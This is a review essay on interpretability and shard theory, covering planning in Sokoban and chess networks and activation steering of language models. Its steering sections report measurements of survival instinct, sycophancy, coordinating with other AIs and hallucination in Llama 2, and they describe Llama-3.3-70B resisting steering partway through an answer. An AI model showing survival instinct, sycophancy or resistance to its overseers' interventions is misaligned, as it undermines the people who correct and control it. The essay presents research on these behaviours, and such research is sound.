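In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar network's plan from its channels without using probes. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, in most of which a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly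 chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers edited the channels for box and agent movements, the agent took a different action that they had chosen in 88.1 per cent of cases.

They also worked out much of how the network builds its plans. Small patterns of weights extend a route a little at a time. If the route runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears there, and the same weights carry that value back along the route, erasing the last few steps. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

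Training penalized the agent 0.1 per step, but its path channels don't record route length. The agent tends to take short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning, and note that its objective differs harmlessly from the training reward.

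### Could the maze network plan?

In the 2023 discussion of Peli and Alex's post, Turner called an explicit route-finding algorithm "basically ruled out" unless someone changed the architecture quite a bit. The two Sokoban agents don't contradict this, because their memory and repeated layers are the sort of change he meant.

Another experiment by Bush and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Turner's view. They trained a plain stack of 24 residual blocks, with no memory or repetition, to play Sokoban. The probes' predictions improved from layer to layer until about layer 10 for the boxes and layer 16 for the agent. Editing the predicted routes again changed the agent's behaviour and worked best in the first layer, although the researchers had to make the vectors four times as large. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had a workable plan by its tenth layer. The researchers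 describe this evidence as preliminary, but if it holds up, Turner's remark is too strong as a general statement.

He may still be right about the maze network. The Sokoban network has 48 convolutional layers in its residual blocks and keeps an 8 × 8 board at full resolution. The maze network has 15 and shrinks the image as it goes. In a 25 × 25 maze, walking from the start to the top-right corner takes at least 48 steps. A method that extended routes by only a square or so per layer would run out of layers, and the network has no memory to carry an unfinished route over to the next step.

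The maze network solved nearly all its training mazes, so it must extract some information about routes. In one of its early layers, Trim and Grayston saw hints that the mouse's influence spread along the corridors, with a signal for going right in one path and for going up in another. A simple search might begin this way, but they call the patterns fuzzy. A much better test would be to probe the network for representations of the mouse's future moves and then edit those representations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

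### Look-ahead and caution in chess

A chess network can seem to work out the right move and then not play it. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its policy network can also play without the search. The policy network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes its activations easy to relate to the board. It learned by imitating the results of the engine's search, so its training was less direct than the maze agent's.

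Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board, much as Mini and colleagues did when resampling. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the player would move a piece two turns later reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

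These experiments followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then tested what the same network would play if its output were taken from an earlier layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the full network played a different one. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and in 68.3 per cent of these puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move 97 per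 cent of the time, so this is another case in which a policy and a value estimate disagree.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead, since the late layers increasingly favoured moves that reduced the opponent's threats. When they steered the network to give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

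In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering recovered 62.4 per cent of those that an earlier layer had solved, and it solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. This large difference suggests that the steering often restored a solution the network had already found. Some of the gains may have another cause, because puzzles tend to reward bold moves and a bolder network will get some right without having worked out the solution. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously got right.

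The training objective didn't favour caution in these positions either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. They think the network learned a preference that usually works and applies it even in positions where it fails.

This resembles shard theory's claim that learned tendencies compete to control a decision. But safe play in chess is a means of winning, so the conflict may be between two ways of pursuing one goal. The study also doesn't show that the preference for safety gets stronger in particular situations, as a shard should.

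### Planning with more than one goal

In his 2023 exchange, Turner said that shard agents can be "very consequentialist". He distinguished choosing actions by their predicted consequences from running a clear-cut search for whatever best serves a single fixed objective. An agent could choose by predicted consequences while its goals varied with the situation. For example, the mouse might plan one route to the cheese and another to the corner, and be more strongly drawn to the cheese when it is near the top right.

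The Sokoban results leave this possibility open. All targets in Sokoban are worth the same, and the agent has to fill every one, so its goals never conflict. The experiments show how the agent finds routes, but not whether the importance of a destination changes with context.

The Sokoban results suggest a different explanation for why the mouse is less likely to pursue cheese at the end of a long path. If the maze network also grew competing routes toward the cheese and the corner, a short route to the cheese would often be chosen because it connected first. Path distance would then affect the mouse's choice even if its attraction to cheese never changed, so this effect alone is weak evidence for shards. The effect of the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner would still need another explanation.

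Finding that an agent plans would not refute shard theory. Stronger evidence against it would be an agent with several possible targets that chose between them based on one stored value for each target and the length of the route to it, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Changing one of those values should then affect the agent's choices in the same way everywhere. It would also count against shard theory if the agent's apparent changes of goal were actually failures to find a route.

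The Heist agent would be a good subject for such a test. An experimenter could remove the locks from many mazes and vary how far the agent is from each object. If the agent still preferred the blue key when the gem was close by and the key was at the end of a long corridor, a fixed order would be the simpler explanation. If the preference weakened as the mazes looked less like those in training, with the distances held constant, shard theory would explain the result better.

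## How did the maze experiments lead to steering language models?

The cheese vector is computed by running a network twice and subtracting one run's activations from the other's. Nothing in this method is specific to mazes. Turner soon suspected that it would also work on language models, and by August 2023 he and others had used it to change the topic and tone of text from GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019.

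### The value-editing conjecture

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", which says that simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining it. In his example, an experimenter would run a language model on text that leads it to give nice answers and on text that leads it to give unpleasant ones, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. Adding this "niceness vector" whenever the model ran should make it nicer. Turner thought that if such an easy edit could remove most of the mouse's cheese-seeking, perhaps a simple edit could also remove deception from a sophisticated model.

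He gave a 60 per cent chance that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without any training. On 4 March he lowered this to 35 per cent, because a few other vectors had failed on the maze network. Five days later he raised it to 65 per cent, citing new results and related research he had since learned about. The new results may have included the top-right vector.

Turner has since called the conjecture his most successful prediction. In 2024 he described the 60 per cent as his confidence that the technique would be a big deal for language models, but the forecast he recorded was narrower. He wrote at the time that he was ambivalent about strong versions of the conjecture, and he treated whether the method would work well, deeply or reliably as a separate question. The experiments on GPT-2-XL soon showed that the arithmetic could change what a language model writes,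 but it is much harder to establish whether it can deeply change a model's values.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2-XL keeps 1,600 activations for each token, and each layer updates them by adding to them. The method has four steps:

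1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second.
3. Subtract h₋ from h₊ and multiply the result by a coefficient c, which sets the strength of the edit.
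4. Run the model on the user's text up to the same layer, add the result to the activations of the first few tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

If h stands for the normal activations at those tokens, the edited ones are

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

This is the same operation as adding the cheese vector, with c in place of α.

To illustrate the method, Turner and colleagues imagine a model with only one activation per token. The user's text is "I love dogs", and at layer 6 the three words have the values 20, 35 and 5. The steering prompt is "wedding", which has the value 36 at that layer, and the contrasting prompt is blank. If the blank prompt contributes 0 and c is 1, the value for "I" becomes 20 + 36 = 56. The values for "love" and "dogs" are unchanged at layer 6, but in later layers each token's value also depends on the tokens before it, so the final value for "dogs" changes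 from 12 to 15.

In one published example, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team generated three completions for each demonstration and published the most compelling pair, so these examples show that the method can produce such changes, but not how often.

### What the vectors changed

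The best measurements for GPT-2-XL come from a vector for weddings. When the team added it at the most effective layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Adding the vector at the first layer also worked, and the effect grew up to layer 6 and then declined.

The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With the vector, perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents fell to 0.875 times its usual value. It barely changed on unrelated sentences, where it was 0.994 times the usual value. The model also recalled general facts about as well as before.

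For other topics, a vector made from a single word raised the share of relevant completions by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", where it didn't help. Turner and colleagues then tested a love–hate vector on two newer models, Meta's OPT and LLaMA-3. In the sentiment tests, the model had to continue a film review in the opposite mood.

| Test | Model | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
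| Toxicity score (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative review turned positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Positive review turned negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

These effects are moderate. In the sentiment tests, steering also made the text about 1.5 to 3 times worse on the team's measure of fluency.

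Some vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model's output as hostile as before, and a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced garbled text. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and didn't find one.

### Is the vector a hidden prompt?

The cheese vector mostly keeps information about the cheese from reaching the later layers of the maze network. A wedding vector could be similarly superficial if it only made GPT-2-XL behave as though the text began with the word "weddings". Turner and colleagues tested this in two ways.

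They first put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. This helped the model predict wedding-related sentences about as much as the vector did, with a perplexity ratio of 0.890. But on unrelated sentences the ratio was 1.132, so the word made prediction noticeably worse, whereas the vector had not.

They also took a vector for anger, which normally works when added at layer 20, and replaced it with the difference between the model's representations of "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed them. This had little or no effect on how angry the text was. Using activations from just before layer 2 made the text angrier, though less so than the normal vector. Much of the processing that turns the word into something that changes the model's tone evidently happens in the early layers.

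These experiments show that the vectors do more than insert a word. They don't show that the vectors change the model's goals, because later layers might simply be responding to a richer representation of a topic or mood. Turner and colleagues speculate that activation addition changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", but they didn't test this. They had also stopped calling the method algebraic value editing, which their forum post about the paper, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, describes as a "more theory-laden" name.

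### Averaging over many pairs

A direction found from a single pair of prompts is noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how common they are and which words usually follow them, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023), which Turner co-authored, reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

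Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, A and B. One answer shows the behaviour of interest, such as agreeing to let developers change the model, and the other shows its opposite. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(qᵢ, positive answer) − a(qᵢ, negative answer)]

Here, a(q, answer) is the activations at the chosen layer after question q and the answer. To steer the model, they added a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

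Suppose each pair's difference is the direction for the behaviour plus something peculiar to that question. If the peculiar parts are independent, averaging n pairs shrinks them in proportion to 1/√n, so 400 pairs reduce them to a twentieth of their usual size. Averaging also cancels the effect of the answer letters if the behaviour corresponds to A in half the questions and B in the other half, but it can't remove a quirk that all the questions share.

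The researchers compared the vector with a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. Each average covers 50 questions that the researchers had not used to make the vector.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
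| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector alone beat the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two beat the prompt alone for five. The vector failed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding it slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, and subtracting it lowered the probability further, to 0.56. This doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that the method consistently steers all the behaviours tested.

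Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, training it further on the same questions to change its weights. In GPT-4's ratings of the models' free-form answers, fine-tuning increased the target behaviour more than the vector did in five of the seven cases, and the vector did better in the other two, sycophancy and preferring immediate reward. Combining the two helped in some cases, but adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less.

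The researchers describe the harm to the model's general abilities as minimal. On general-knowledge questions with two options each, the 13B model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.57 to 0.65 with it. Guessing would score 0.5, so in the worst case the vector removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

### Who deserves the credit?

The idea of adding vectors to a network's activations is older than the maze experiments. By 2016, researchers had used a "smile vector" to make faces smile in generated images. Nishant Subramani and colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022 and used such vectors to make a language model produce chosen sentences almost perfectly. They found each vector by gradient descent, adjusting it little by little until the model produced the right output, whereas activation addition computes a vector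 by subtracting one set of activations from another.

Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time. They trained probes to find the parts of a language model that respond differently to true and false statements, then shifted the activations there to make the model more truthful. Turner and colleagues note that this method used dozens of examples, while their own can use two prompts.

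In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its language model altered internally to keep talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner responded that the maze paper and the GPT-2-XL paper get too little credit for the growth of activation steering. He pointed out that he had recorded his forecast in January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors".

That phrase leaves out Subramani and colleagues, whom his own paper credits. It is more accurate if it refers only to vectors computed by subtraction. The maze experiments deserve credit for showing how much a subtraction could change a trained agent's behaviour, and for prompting an early, explicit forecast about language models. They also led directly to the work on GPT-2-XL, since Turner, Ulisse Mini and Monte MacDiarmid worked on both papers. But researchers were already steering language models before the maze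 experiments, and Li and colleagues' work suggests that a method much like activation addition would soon have appeared anyway.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector is useful in practice only if it does something better than a written instruction or a little training can. In later comparisons, steering has often done worse than these alternatives. On AxBench, a large 2025 benchmark, methods that edit activations did consistently worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations down into simpler parts, did particularly poorly.

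Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They found that features chosen and named using labelled examples performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. The poor scores on AxBench therefore seem partly due to choosing the wrong features. However, a method that needs labelled examples loses some of its advantage over fine-tuning.

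At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 models more accurate with steering vectors. Contrastive activation addition had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not transfer to Gemini 1.5. They therefore trained their vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They compared the vectors with LoRA and with putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt.

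| Method | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On this test, the vector worked at least as well on the second version as on the first. It lost its advantage over prompting because the newer models learned much more from examples in the prompt. Combining the vector with LoRA gave the best score on the first version, 93.3 per cent, but did not help on the second.

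Another apparent gain, from 25 to 56 per cent on a separate test of made-up answers, disappeared when the team discovered that the test's labels were reversed. The team also concluded that TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, so the large gains in the table may reflect simple patterns in the questions rather than greater truthfulness. Turner and Kurzeja called the result largely negative and ended the project.

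Steering still works better than prompting in some settings. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made eight vectors for social biases, such as age, gender and racial bias. The vectors improved scores by an average of 12.8 per cent on BBQ, the bias test they were tuned for, and beat prompting in every case. The improvement was 8.3 per cent on a second test and only 1 per cent on a third, so much of the benefit may depend on tuning the vectors for each test.

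Anthropic's persona vectors come closest to Turner's original idea of a niceness vector. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the procedure starts from a written description of a personality trait and automatically generates contrasting examples. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has accidentally introduced. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present without changing the model. Monitoring may stay useful for longer than suppression, since prompting can't replace it.

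### Why vectors sometimes backfire

Steering can improve results on average while having the opposite of its intended effect in many cases. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs.

One cause of unreliable steering is that the training pairs point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the direction of each pair's difference with the direction of the average. Steering worked better when the pairs pointed roughly the same way, while variation in the size of the individual vectors mattered much less. If half the pairs point north-east and half point south-east, their average points east, which is wrong for all of them.

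Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of success was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

The ratio divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by a measure of how widely the examples scatter within each group. Its correlation with success was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation. In artificial data with a known correct direction, a high ratio also meant that averaging had recovered that direction well.

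*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), an earlier study of 50 behaviours, found no meaningful relationship between the separation of positive and negative examples and the quality of steering. This seems to conflict with Bhattarai and Alhanai's result, but both could be correct because the studies used different measures. The earlier study measured only the distance between the two groups, not the scatter within them. If the groups are 3 units apart, the ratio is 9 / 2 = 4.5 when each has a variance of 1 and 0.045 when each has a variance of 100, but the distance is the same in both cases. The earlier study also scored how strongly the steered text showed the trait, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed as the vector got stronger.

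Azizi and colleagues propose another cause. Changing a steering vector slightly has little effect on the output in most directions, but in a few "sharp" directions it can change the output greatly and unpredictably. The researchers estimated the 15 sharpest directions and removed them from the vector. This took away only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length, so the vector still pointed almost the same way, but it outperformed the original in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote free-form text.

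This is a promising result for a correction that takes little effort, but the experiment used only 20 pairs to make each vector, where Panickssery and colleagues had used hundreds. With so few pairs, more of the original vector is likely to be noise, so the correction might help less with a vector made from a larger set.

### Do stronger models resist?

The published tests mostly use models that are small or several years old, and there are signs that steering becomes harder as models improve. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) fitted a curve to the largest effect that contrastive activation addition achieved in models with x billion parameters:

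peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

This formula gives about 0.21 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.09 for one with 13 billion, after which the curve is almost flat. It deserves little weight because Llama 2 came in only three main sizes, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points that fall and then level off.

Graziano and colleagues, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a more specific form of resistance. They steered models toward topics unrelated to the user's request. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway through an answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did this in 3.8 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for smaller models. Instructions designed to encourage these recoveries made them four times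 as common. The researchers also found 26 internal features that contribute to the recoveries, and switching those features off made recoveries a quarter less common.

Models trained to reason at length may also be harder to steer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a steering vector changed the rate at which a Llama model chose tempting wrong answers by 37.5 percentage points. In a model trained to imitate a reasoning model's output, the same kind of steering changed the rate by at most 5 points, in no consistent direction.

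The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that researchers should plan for single-vector steering to fail. It compares a weak steering vector to an intrusive thought, which people usually notice and don't act on, and a strong one to a delusion. The recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B fit this comparison, but they are rare, and the comparison gives no reason to expect failure at any particular time.

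### What steering implies for shard theory

The weaker form of Turner's conjecture has held up well, since simple arithmetic on activations can change many aspects of what a language model writes. Shard theory did not strongly predict this result, even though Turner, its best-known proponent, made the forecast while studying a supposed cheese shard. He gave it a probability of 60 per cent, and at one point 35 per cent. The result favours shard theory only to the extent that people with other views would have thought it less likely than he did.

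Many views other than shard theory also allow for steering. An experimenter could redirect even a planner with one fixed objective by editing its internal representations, as in the maze experiments. Steering could also work on a network with no goals, as long as its later layers respond to a topic or mood that earlier layers detected.

The shard explanation fits GPT-2-XL especially poorly. Steering works on this model even though its developers trained it to predict text and never rewarded it for pursuing anything. Llama 2 Chat was trained with rewards, but Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors computed from the original Llama 2, which had not had that training, also steered the chat version. Reward therefore can't have created the features behind those vectors, although it may have changed how the chat model uses them.

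None of the steering experiments tested shard theory's most distinctive claim, that the history of rewards explains which tendencies a network acquires and when they are active. A defender of the theory could reply that learning to predict text also produces tendencies that depend on context. That may be true, but a defender who relies on it abandons the claim about rewards. The best-supported explanations for why a vector backfires on some inputs involve inconsistent training pairs and noisy vectors, so these failures are weak evidence that context matters, and nobody has used a model's reward history to predict which inputs will cause them.
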